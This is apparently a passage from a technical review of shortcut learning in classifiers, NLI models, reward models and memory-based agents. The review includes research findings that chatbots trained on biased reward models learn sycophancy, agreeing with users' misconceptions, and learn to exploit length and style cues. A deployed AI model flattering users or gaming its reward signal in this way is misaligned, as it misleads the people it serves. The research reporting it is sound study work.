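SpRAy can only separate shortcuts that leave a consistent pattern in the maps. Delzer and Bender tried using it to label images by a known cue in datasets of 1,000 images, where the rarest combinations of label and cue had ten images each. It was almost perfect for small squares on light or dark backgrounds. It did much worse on face photographs with a watermark that varied from faint to bold, where only six of the 30 images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

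Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender usually drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) had introduced such plots as an extension of SpRAy. One plotting method tended to split a large group into several, which could mislead someone who didn't know how many groups to expect. The results also depended heavily on which layer of the network supplied the maps. Delzer and Bender knew the right answer and could keep adjusting the settings until the clusters matched it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reached the same results.

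In two datasets, SpRAy missed the intended cue but found a different one. It grouped photographs of people by background colour instead of gender, and tissue images by a black bar across the picture instead of the colour difference between images from two hospitals. The black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue.

This attempt failed to label a known cue, but it arguably succeeded as discovery, since nobody had been looking for either pattern. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the new cues, though, and did not measure how much the networks relied on them. It is also uncertain how much models rely on the dark corners that Friedrich and colleagues noticed in skin-lesion photographs.

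### Looking for clusters of errors

Another approach, slice discovery, looks for slices, or sets of examples that share some characteristic, on which a model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays by the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These networks often miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet. If those errors form a cluster, a person might notice what the patients have in common.

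The Domino method has three steps. First, it uses a model trained on images and text together to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that images and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then clusters the images using these numbers, the true labels and the classifier's predictions, which encourages each cluster to contain one kind of error. Finally, it describes each cluster by averaging the numbers for its images, subtracting the average for the most common class, and picking the phrase whose numbers best match the result.

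Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known failing slices, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photograph settings where a spurious correlation had caused the failures, the phrase Domino ranked first was the slice's correct name or a synonym 41% of the time, and the correct name was among its top ten phrases 55% of the time.

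For these correlation slices, a much simpler method, sorting the examples by true label and prediction, did better than Domino's clustering. This is probably because, when a model relies on a shortcut, many of its errors of one type already share the misleading cue.

Slice discovery needs labelled examples on which the model fails. The ISIC archive, for example, contains no images of cancers with patches, so no algorithm could use it to discover that a patch-reliant classifier would miss them. Even when a dataset contains such failures, there may be very few. In a random sample of 1,000 images with the same mixture as the UrbanCars training set, the standard network would make about 24 errors. The background alone would be misleading in about eight of these, the object alone in six or seven, both in about two, and neither in about seven.

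A person must also interpret the clusters correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed clusters of images to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe what an object-detection model was failing to detect, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then found new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy on that object.

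By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's clusters were correct, compared with 49% for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random collections was statistically significant.

Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a cluster seemed to make sense. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a cluster fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group and leave out similar images that the model gets right. Three students saw each cluster, and for 75% of the clusters, at least one of them gave a different description from the others.

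Even a correct description shows only where a model fails, not why. The model might miss broccoli on pizza because it relies on plates as a shortcut, or because the pieces are small and half covered in cheese.

### Language models that propose shortcuts

Newer tools use a language model to form hypotheses. *LADDER* (2024) describes a tool that uses one to propose attributes that might explain a classifier's errors, then compares the classifier's performance with and without each attribute. For a waterbird classifier, "water" would be a correct proposal. According to *LADDER*, an earlier tool called HiBug prompted a language model for likely biases without giving it any text about the data, so the model's suggestions had to come from general knowledge.

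*VISLIX* (2025) uses models that handle images and text to summarise what the errors in a slice have in common. The person checking an object detector can then explore the images by typing queries. This division of work is sensible because a language model can suggest many more possible patterns than a person could, and the person can look for images that contradict them.

These proposals still need the same checks as the students' descriptions. A classifier might do worse on images with an attribute because the attribute makes the task harder, so someone still has to edit the attribute and test the classifier. Tools that describe images in words are also likely to miss cues that are hard to describe. They would probably not propose the faint traces of image compression that Stojnić and colleagues found unless someone had already suggested looking for them.

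### Several patterns from one known attribute

A method from August 2026 finds more detail but needs more information to start with. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shortcut may appear in different places in different images, so a single average map can hide it. The researchers begin with a named attribute, such as a patient's sex, and train two extra models. A reference model learns the same task as the audited model, from data in which the attribute is roughly balanced. An attribute model learns to predict the attribute.

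For each image, they divide the three models' attribution maps into a grid and rank the squares by importance. They then measure how far the audited model's map agrees with the attribute model's map beyond what the reference model's map explains. This is a partial correlation:

ρ = (r_TA − r_TR × r_AR) / √((1 − r_TR²)(1 − r_AR²)),

where each r is the correlation between two maps, and T, A and R stand for the audited, attribute and reference models. Suppose the audited and attribute maps have a correlation of 0.6, but each also has a correlation of 0.7 with the reference map. Then ρ is only 0.22, because most of the agreement comes from areas that all three maps highlight.

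Mapping each square's contribution to ρ shows where the shortcut may be, and a similar calculation gives a map for the task. A clustering method then sorts these pairs of maps into recurring patterns, usually eight. Achara and colleagues tested this on five datasets in which they had strengthened one correlation. In chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute, the shortcut patterns were concentrated around the breast shadow and areas below the lungs. In a hair-colour task, the model misclassified nine of the ten images that best represented one pattern. Of those ten, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, which is consistent with the rarity of blond men in the training data.

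The fifth of images that the method ranked as riskiest contained well over a fifth of the model's errors. The researchers then used the maps to weaken shortcut features and strengthen task features inside the network. For one network on chest X-rays, this cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 36.9 points to 24.1 and raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points. For the same type of network on tissue images from different hospitals, the gap shrank less, from 31.6 points to 28.5, perhaps because differences in staining and scanners affect the whole image.

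However, the maps are not direct evidence of what the model uses. A square can contribute to ρ because both models give it unexpectedly little importance. Covering the supposed shortcut areas had inconsistent effects, and it widened the gap on the tissue images.

All the patterns for a dataset relate to the one attribute the researchers chose. Someone who suspected a sex shortcut could use the method to learn that a model detects sex from several parts of an X-ray, but not that it also uses a hospital tag unrelated to sex. Achara and colleagues suggest using slice discovery to propose attributes, then applying their method to each.

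### Confirming a suspicion and making a discovery

Inspection is most reliable when someone already suspects a particular shortcut. They can choose images that contain the cue, generate an explanation for the class associated with it, and test the result by editing the cue in the image. The false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments show why the editing step matters. The source tag and the aeroplane padding are convincing examples because the researchers changed each one and saw the predictions change.

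There is no fixed procedure for discovering unsuspected shortcuts, and failing to find any is weak evidence that a model is sound. The cue may be invisible in saliency maps, absent from the images someone viewed, or so closely tied to the label that relying on it causes no errors in the available data. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give people a false sense of security.

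Finding one shortcut is also much easier than finding them all. Suppose a model has three shortcuts, and an inspection has a 36% chance of finding each, independently of the others. That is Domino's success rate on its benchmark, and real rates could be higher or lower. The inspection would find at least one shortcut 74% of the time but all three only 5% of the time. In most cases, the developers would find a shortcut to repair but remain unaware of at least one other.

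## Does the same problem arise in language models?

Language models learn accidental patterns too, as the fine-tuning experiments on insecure code showed. Much of the early work on such patterns concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The labels for these three cases are entailment, contradiction and neutral.

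### Two shortcuts in language inference

Most studies use two large collections, SNLI and MNLI. Researchers built them by showing crowd workers a premise and asking for one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes the cues this process introduced. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence, so negation words came to predict contradiction. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, such as providing for the woman's family.

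A classifier can therefore guess the label without the premise, much as other classifiers detected disease from the silences in a recording. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) reached 61.8% accuracy on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI from the hypothesis alone. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. Asking language models to write the hypotheses doesn't avoid the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar cues in such data. Classifiers trained on examples from one language model also did much better on examples from other language models than on SNLI, so different language models may produce similar cues.

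The other well-known shortcut is word overlap. In MNLI, a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise usually follows from it. HANS, a test set that McCoy and colleagues built in 2019, includes pairs that share many words but where the hypothesis doesn't follow, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor".

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, tried to correct each shortcut in BERT, a widely used language model. They first trained a weak classifier that had only the misleading cue. Let β be the probability it gives the correct label. They then took the probabilities p from an ordinary BERT model and softened them:

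new pⱼ = pⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−β).

Suppose the ordinary model gives the three labels probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. If the cue alone gives the correct label a probability of 80%, the softened probabilities are 47%, 26% and 26%. A final model learns to match these, so it becomes less confident on examples where the cue alone strongly predicts the correct label.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Overlap test (HANS) | Examples the hypothesis doesn't give away |
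|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 84.3% | 61.1% | 76.8% |
| Corrected for overlap | 84.3% | 69.1% | not tested |
| Corrected for hypothesis cues | 84.6% | not tested | 78.3% |

Both corrections worked to some extent without reducing ordinary accuracy. But the two cells that would show whether correcting one shortcut strengthened the other are empty.

Some evidence comes from He and colleagues, who trained a main model together with a fixed, biased classifier. They multiplied the two sets of probabilities, so the main model learned mostly from examples the biased classifier got wrong. They tried three biased classifiers that used different cues, and evaluated the main models on two challenge test sets. The corrected models consistently beat standard training, with the largest gains when the biased classifier used the cues that the test targeted. This fits the other shortcuts persisting better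 than it fits them growing stronger, because a stronger shortcut should have pushed accuracy on its own test below that of standard training.

A gain on a challenge test can also hide a new kind of error. Utama and colleagues trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions, then tested it on pairs that share most of their words. Standard BERT got 96.9% of the duplicates right but 9.8% of the non-duplicates. After a correction like He and colleagues', the figures were 71.0% and 49.9%. The corrected model answered "duplicate" less often, including when that was correct, much as the gradient penalty on skin lesions made a classifier miss more cancers.

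The same researchers also tried correcting BERT without naming a cue, in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020). They trained a copy of the model for several passes on a small sample and used it as the biased classifier. In a test with a planted cue, they added to some hypotheses a number that usually matched the label. BERT soon scored 100% where the number was right and almost zero where it was wrong, which suggests that a model can come to rely on such a cue early in training. Reweighting the examples using the biased copy raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%, compared with 69.2% for a version that targeted overlap. The researchers expect the copy to pick up several biases at once, but it might not if the model learns one shortcut much sooner than another, as happened on UrbanCars.

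### Is every word that predicts the label a shortcut?

Gardner and colleagues took a strict position in *Competency Problems* (2021). For tasks that require understanding language, they argued, no single word should predict the label. Even "amazing" shouldn't by itself indicate a positive film review, since the reviewer may be negating it or being sarcastic. Any correlation between one word and the label is therefore spurious, and they proposed testing for it with

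z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of examples containing the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label and p₀ is the share expected by chance. Suppose that 36% of the examples containing a word are contradictions, when chance would give 33.3%. With 100 examples, z is 0.6, which means little. With 10,000, it is 5.7, far too large to be chance. Collecting more data from the same kind of crowd worker thus makes small biases stand out more clearly from noise, which gives a model more evidence for using them.

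In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), Schwartz and Stanovsky replied that balancing the data word by word can't solve the problem. For example, a dataset might contain four reviews: "good" and "not bad", which are positive, and "bad" and "not good", which are negative. Each of the three words appears equally often with both labels, but the pairs "not bad" and "not good" still predict the label perfectly. A model needs to learn those pairs, and balancing them too would leave nothing to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

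Schwartz and Stanovsky also worried that thorough balancing would remove common sense and knowledge of the world, which often take the form of correlations. They preferred giving models more context, letting them decline to answer, and relying less on training with large datasets. Their objection applies to any repair that works from a list of spurious features. Even a list of every word in the language leaves out combinations of words, and a longer list eventually includes core features.

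### Patterns that a program can test

*UNMASK* tries to separate patterns that merely predict a label from those a classifier uses. It does so in five steps:

1. A language model looks at training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false, such as whether the two sentences share more than two words.
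2. Another language model checks the expressions, and the program merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps patterns that predict a label, and repeats the check on examples set aside for the purpose. On MNLI, 625 proposals shrank to ten patterns.
4. The program checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
5. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label reliably falls by more than a small threshold, the pattern counts as one the classifier uses.

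In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. Tests confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. Five of the patterns show the range. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop in probability after the edit | Models that use it |
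|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

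The average drop for the pattern in the last row was almost as large as for negation, so it seems doubtful as the paper's example of a strong correlation that models ignore. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples. Three of the nine confirmed patterns measure word overlap in different ways, so the nine aren't all separate shortcuts. The editor also removes co-occurring patterns together, so each drop may include the effects of several.

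In film reviews, words such as "terrible" and "superb" strongly predicted the label, but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test passed the editing step. When an edit replaced the word but kept the opinion, BERT's answer hardly changed. This result is compatible with Gardner and colleagues' claim, which is about the data rather than what a particular model uses.

The confirmed patterns can also define groups for a repair. The best repair raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's score varies a lot between training runs, which may be why it starts lower here than in Utama and colleagues' work. On online comments, where the classifier has to recognise abuse without relying on mentions of religion, race or other identities, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier repair with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%.

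The proposals can be incomplete. For those comments, the ten selected patterns covered six of the eight identities that people had labelled, but not "male" or "female". More fundamentally, UNMASK can't test anything that doesn't fit into a true-or-false expression, including topic and writing style, so there may be patterns even when it finds none.

Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) had a similar problem in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, where they trained simple classifiers to imitate a language model's answers from hand-written surface patterns alone. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a task about proteins, agreement reached 0.73, so the patterns explained much of the model's behaviour. On SNLI, agreement with BERT was only 0.34, even when the patterns included the known cues of negation and hypothesis length.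 BERT may have been using the meaning of the sentences, or many rarer patterns that nobody had listed. They note that this method can find dominant patterns only when researchers know what to look for.

### Why reward models prefer long answers

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

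Longer answers often contain more useful information, so length helps predict which answer people prefer. But padding an answer doesn't improve it. A reward model that gives points for length itself is using a shortcut, and training can turn a small preference into a large one. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. With this penalty, the best-scoring chatbot gives each answer y a probability proportional to

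π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the probability before training, R(y) is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5, one extra point for length makes an answer e², or 7.4, times as likely relative to an equally good shorter one.

Reward models respond to many other cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates vagueness by having a model rewrite a vague answer more precisely at about the same length. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), public reward models often score agreement with a user's misconception higher than a correction.

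### What happened after a length correction

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested whether correcting for length affects other biases. They trained a small Llama chatbot with a strong public reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. They used three values of λ and ran the training four times with each. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest value, the averages changed as follows:

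| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the chatbot states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, didn't change significantly either. There was some reason to expect it to increase, because in a separate analysis of 14,375 answers to people who described a conflict in which they were at fault, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't.

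Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. But the reward model was the same as before, so it did not reward confidence any more than it had. As in the three-cue example, a bias had more effect on behaviour even though its weight had not increased. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discourages hedging. However, the rise in confidence is small, and the 15-point fall in accuracy may have another cause, such as shorter responses leaving less room to work out an answer.

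A simplified model in the same paper explains why the effect can go either way. Suppose the score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each with a variance of 1 in the chatbot's original answers. Removing length from the score changes the trained chatbot's average confidence by

−ρ/β,

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in those original answers. If longer answers tend to contain more hedging, ρ is negative and confidence rises. If longer answers tend to sound more confident, removing length lowers confidence as well. The same formula applies to quality, with ρ as the correlation between length and quality.

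Common benchmarks for reward models can't show which of these will happen, because they score a fixed set of answers and ρ depends on the chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four chatbots that would react differently to a correction that looks identical on any such benchmark. Their term "bias substitution" covers more than amplification. It means any increase or decrease in another bias when quality fails to improve, and in the proof's example the other bias shrinks.

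The researchers also reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training. None reported both the quality of the trained model's answers and the changes in its other biases. Twelve reported better answers after training, so some of those corrections may have fully succeeded.

### Corrections that go too far

Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, penalised long answers enough to prefer some short wrong answers to long correct ones.

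Fein and colleagues corrected this by editing the reward model's activations. They averaged the activations for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers, and removed the resulting direction from every new activation. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

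The same method reduced a bias against expressions of uncertainty in all five models, and a bias towards answers in certain positions in three of them. Removing all three biases together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%, so correcting several biases can leave a reward model nearly as accurate as before.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question a reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the model preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Editing the model's activations could not reduce this error without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The signal for agreement apparently overlaps with signals the model needs.

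Whether a correction appears to work also depends on how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that removes the overall relationship between answer length and reward score. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the method cut the average correlation strength from 0.316 to 0.037. But a chatbot learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models now penalised length, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

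Another approach limits what a reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) calculates the reward from scores on a written list of qualities, which makes it harder for the model to learn a bias that depends on anything else. The model can still learn a bias that depends on a listed quality. One such model learned to reward sycophancy, even though the written principles behind its training data discouraged it. Because sycophancy was on the list, the researchers could penalise it directly, which greatly reduced the effect of users' stated opinions on the chatbot's ratings of a text.

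### Spurious patterns in an agent's memory

Some AI agents store notes from earlier tasks and retrieve them later, which creates another source of spurious correlations. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household agent that has to heat food. The type of task both causes the agent to retrieve notes that mention a microwave and makes the microwave the right place to go. The agent may then learn to go to the microwave whenever a note mentions one.

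The study tested four memory systems with three language models. Memory improved performance on ordinary tasks, but it also made agents much more likely to follow spurious patterns. With one Qwen model on household tasks, the A-Mem system raised the success rate from 51.9% to 76.3%. The agent followed patterns with a recorded common cause in 39.5% of cases, up from 10.6%, and patterns with an unrecorded common cause in 61.8%, up from 7.3%.

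Patterns with unrecorded causes were the most damaging type in most of the tests, as we would expect if leftover confounders are the hardest to correct. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers put a correlation in this category when their records contained neither a common cause nor a path linking the two variables, so the category may mix several kinds of correlation. Also, an agent without memory has less opportunity to follow a pattern that appears in stored notes.

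Memory can also make an error last, because a misleading note remains available for later tasks and the agent's resulting actions may become new notes that support the same mistake. The researchers therefore designed CAMEL, a correction that acts both when the agent stores a note and when it retrieves one. It removes the part of a note's internal representation that reflects shared context, then gives a lower rank to notes whose relevance depends on that context. CAMEL reduced reliance on all three types of spurious pattern in the study, including those with unrecorded causes, and kept or improved performance on ordinary tasks. Like the fixes for invisible camera traces, it seems to have weakened several cues at once by targeting something they share.

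## Why diagnose with synthetic data, and what can it not show?

In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, a penalty overcame a network's reliance on a square planted in images of handwritten digits, but it left accuracy on images of skin lesions roughly unchanged. The digit result is easy to interpret because the square was the only cue the researchers had planted. With the lesions, the penalty may have failed, or it may have worked and the network used another cue instead.

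Suppose a model relies heavily on cue A and slightly on cue B, and researchers know only about A. They repair it and test the model on images where neither cue carries any information about the label. Accuracy is 75%, the same as before. At least three things could have happened (the numbers are invented):

| After the repair | A and B agree | Only A misleads | Only B misleads | Both mislead | Average |
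|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repair failed | 100% | 60% | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| B replaced A | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| The model stopped using A but got worse at the task | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the researchers had recorded A for each test image, they could rule out the first explanation, because they would see that accuracy no longer depends on A. To tell the other two apart, they would also have to record B, which they don't know about.

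In *Where is the Truth?* (2024), Busch, Kamath and colleagues give this problem as a reason to use synthetic data, where researchers choose the cues themselves. They recommend such data particularly for initial investigations, which is a weaker claim than saying the results will hold elsewhere.

### From formulas to photographs

Researchers can generate all of the data or only a small part of it:

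| Data | What researchers set | What they don't control |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from a formula | Every feature, and how hard it is to learn | Chance patterns in the sample |
| Rendered scenes | Objects, colours and positions | Side effects of perspective and lighting |
| Composites of real photographs | Which pieces appear together | Cues inside each piece, and traces of cutting and pasting |
| Real images with a planted cue | The planted cue | Every other cue |
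| Real images selected to strengthen a natural cue | How often that cue accompanies the label | Every other cue, including those that come with the chosen one |

Researchers who generate data from a formula can even set how simple a shortcut is. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses inputs made of two strings of bits. The core feature is whether the first string has an odd or even number of ones, and the spurious feature is the same property of the second string. Shortening the second string makes the shortcut simpler.

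Sreekumar and Boddeti generated points on a plane and controlled how complicated the correct boundary between the labels was. When a straight line was enough, standard training resisted the spurious feature until about 99% of the training examples came from a setting that linked it to the core feature. Such a threshold would be hard to find with natural data, because nobody can hold the difficulty of the core feature fixed.

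Busch and colleagues rendered scenes of four objects that vary in size, material, shape and colour. A scene is positive if it contains a sphere and a small cube. The training images come in three batches, and in each batch the positive scenes also contain a kind of object that the negative scenes lack: a blue object in the first, a metal one in the second and a large one in the third.

Even a fully generated dataset can have an unintended solution. In one version of this dataset, each giveaway appears only in its own batch, so the rule "positive if anything is blue, metal or large" fits every training image without using spheres or cubes. This rule would label about 99.8% of scenes positive if the objects' properties were random. In a stricter version, one batch's giveaway can appear in another batch's negative scenes. Any rule that fits all three batches can then misclassify a negative scene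 only if the scene contains all three giveaways. Busch and colleagues could prove this without training a network because they had written the rules as logical formulas.

Rendering can also link features that researchers meant to keep separate. *On Causally Disentangled Representations* (2021) introduces images in which a large object far away can cover as many pixels as a small one nearby, so apparent size depends partly on depth.

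Medical images are harder to generate. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes SimBA, a tool that deforms a template of an average brain. One local deformation represents the disease, another the bias, and a global one gives each subject a different brain. This avoids the unknown confounders in real scans, but an expert has to choose the regions to deform locally.

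In composite images such as those in UrbanCars, researchers choose which car goes with which background, but each car still comes from a photograph with its own lighting, sharpness and compression. If the urban and country cars tended to come from different kinds of photograph, those traces would be another cue to the type of car, and randomising the backgrounds wouldn't remove it. Stojnić and colleagues did not test composites, but their work on compression suggests that networks could use such traces.

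Selecting real images to strengthen one cue can strengthen others too. Delzer and Bender built a set of tissue images in which 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from another. They intended the shortcut to be the hospitals' different colour casts, but their selection also made every other difference between the hospitals more predictive of the label. As a result, the black bar that SpRAy picked out became a sign of healthy tissue.

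### A small experiment with two cues

In the earlier three-cue example, the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples, A in 95% and B in 93%. A researcher who generates the data can also make A or B random, which gives four possible training sets. The test set contains every combination of label, A and B equally often. The gap for a cue is average accuracy when it agrees with the label minus average accuracy when it misleads. For the best possible predictor, the gaps in percentage points are:

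| Training data | Gap for A | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue informative | 0 | 0 |
| Only A informative | 100 | 0 |
| Only B informative | 0 | 100 |
| Both informative | 50 | 50 |
| Both informative, then A repaired | 0 | 100 |

The repair doubles the gap for B, but a model that could never use A has the same gap. The repair therefore worked, and the gap grew because the model stopped using A, which had happened to keep it smaller. Someone who saw only the last two rows might think that the repair had damaged the model.

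A real network could give other results. If the gap for A stayed near 50, the repair would have failed. If the gap for B exceeded the one in the "only B" row, the repair would have increased reliance on B more than the data alone explain, perhaps by discarding too many examples. In this example the gap for B can't go above 100, so testing for that damage requires a weaker B. If B agreed with the label 80% of the time, the best predictor would follow the core feature once A was gone, and the gap for B should be zero.

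The researcher should also apply the repair to the training set where only B is informative. That set has no shortcut A to remove, so any change in the gap for B is a side effect of the method.

Training five models with the repair and five without it on each of the four sets takes 40 runs. With seven cues there would be 128 training sets, so researchers would have to choose which to use. Zhao and colleagues' study of backgrounds and watermarks used three of the four sets but no repair.

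### Chance correlations

A randomly generated feature is independent of the label on average, but rarely in a particular sample. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples and 10,000 irrelevant features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. A single feature's correlation with the label typically differs from zero by about 0.03. The largest of the 10,000, ignoring its sign, has an average of at most

√(2 ln(2 × 10,000) / 1,000) ≈ 0.14,

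and is usually about 0.13. A feature with that correlation predicts the label correctly in about 56% of the examples.

One such feature is not much use, but a model can combine many. With more features than examples, a linear model can usually fit all 1,000 labels perfectly from irrelevant features, and it would then do no better than guessing on new data. Images easily have this many features. Delzer and Bender trained on only 800 synthetic images, each with 12,288 pixel values and random noise throughout.

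Chance correlations change with every sample, so a researcher can generate a new training set for each run and check whether the result persists. This is rarely possible with patients' scans. Generating 100 times as many examples would also reduce the largest chance correlation to about a tenth of its size.

### What control reveals

Shrestha and colleagues controlled the cues in Biased MNIST, so they could work out why the digit's position had so little effect on their original network.

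In natural data, a weak effect like this could mean that position hardly correlated with the label. Here the researchers knew position was as informative as the other cues, so they suspected the network. A plain convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it has trouble using location. Adding layers that supplied coordinates made position matter much more. A developer who had tested only the plain network might have judged position harmless, then created a shortcut by adding such layers.

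With generated data, researchers can also train the model that a perfect repair should produce. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares networks trained on coloured digits with one trained on grey digits, which has no colour to use. Their accuracies after the relationship between colour and label changed were:

| Training images | Standard training | IRM | Adversarial method aimed at colour | Grey digits |
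|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 74.5% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |

With 500 images, the error rate was 31% after standard training and 18% after training on grey digits. Colour therefore accounted for about 13 points, and the other 18 came from having too little data or from the difficulty of the task. With 2,000 images, colour accounted for only 3 points. The same comparison can't be made for a patient's sex in chest X-rays, because there is no way to remove sex from an X-ray and leave everything else unchanged.

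Collecting more data to remove one shortcut can introduce another, a problem Busch and colleagues studied with rendered scenes. They imagine a biologist whose classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. The biologist asks colleagues for photographs with and without snow, but the new husky photographs all have a watermark, which becomes the next shortcut. In the stricter version of their dataset, a network could learn the true rule when trained on all three batches of images together, but could fail when it received them in sequence, even if it kept training on all the earlier images.

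### Do results carry over to medical images?

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ten training methods on one artificial dataset and two medical ones:

- Handwritten digits, where the task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9 and the cue is whether the strokes are thin or thick.
- Chest X-rays, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue is the patient's sex.
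- Eye scans, where the task is to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the cue is a planted filter that weakens a narrow band of image detail.

The cue appeared with its usual label in 95% of training images but in only 5% of images in the most demanding test.

Some of the methods divide the network's internal representation into two parts, z₁ for the diagnosis and z₂ for the cue. They then minimise

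prediction error + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures the statistical dependence between the parts and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The study tried three measures: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy. It also tested adversarial training, and rebalancing, which repeats images from rare groups. The AUCs on the reversed test, where guessing gives 50%, were:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
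|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Adversarial training | 96% | 64% | 93% |
| Adversarial training with rebalancing | 96% | 72% | 92% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| Mutual information | 98% | 85% | 97% |
| Mutual information with rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 97% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91% | 49% | 82% |
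| Maximum mean discrepancy with rebalancing | 97% | 77% | 93% |

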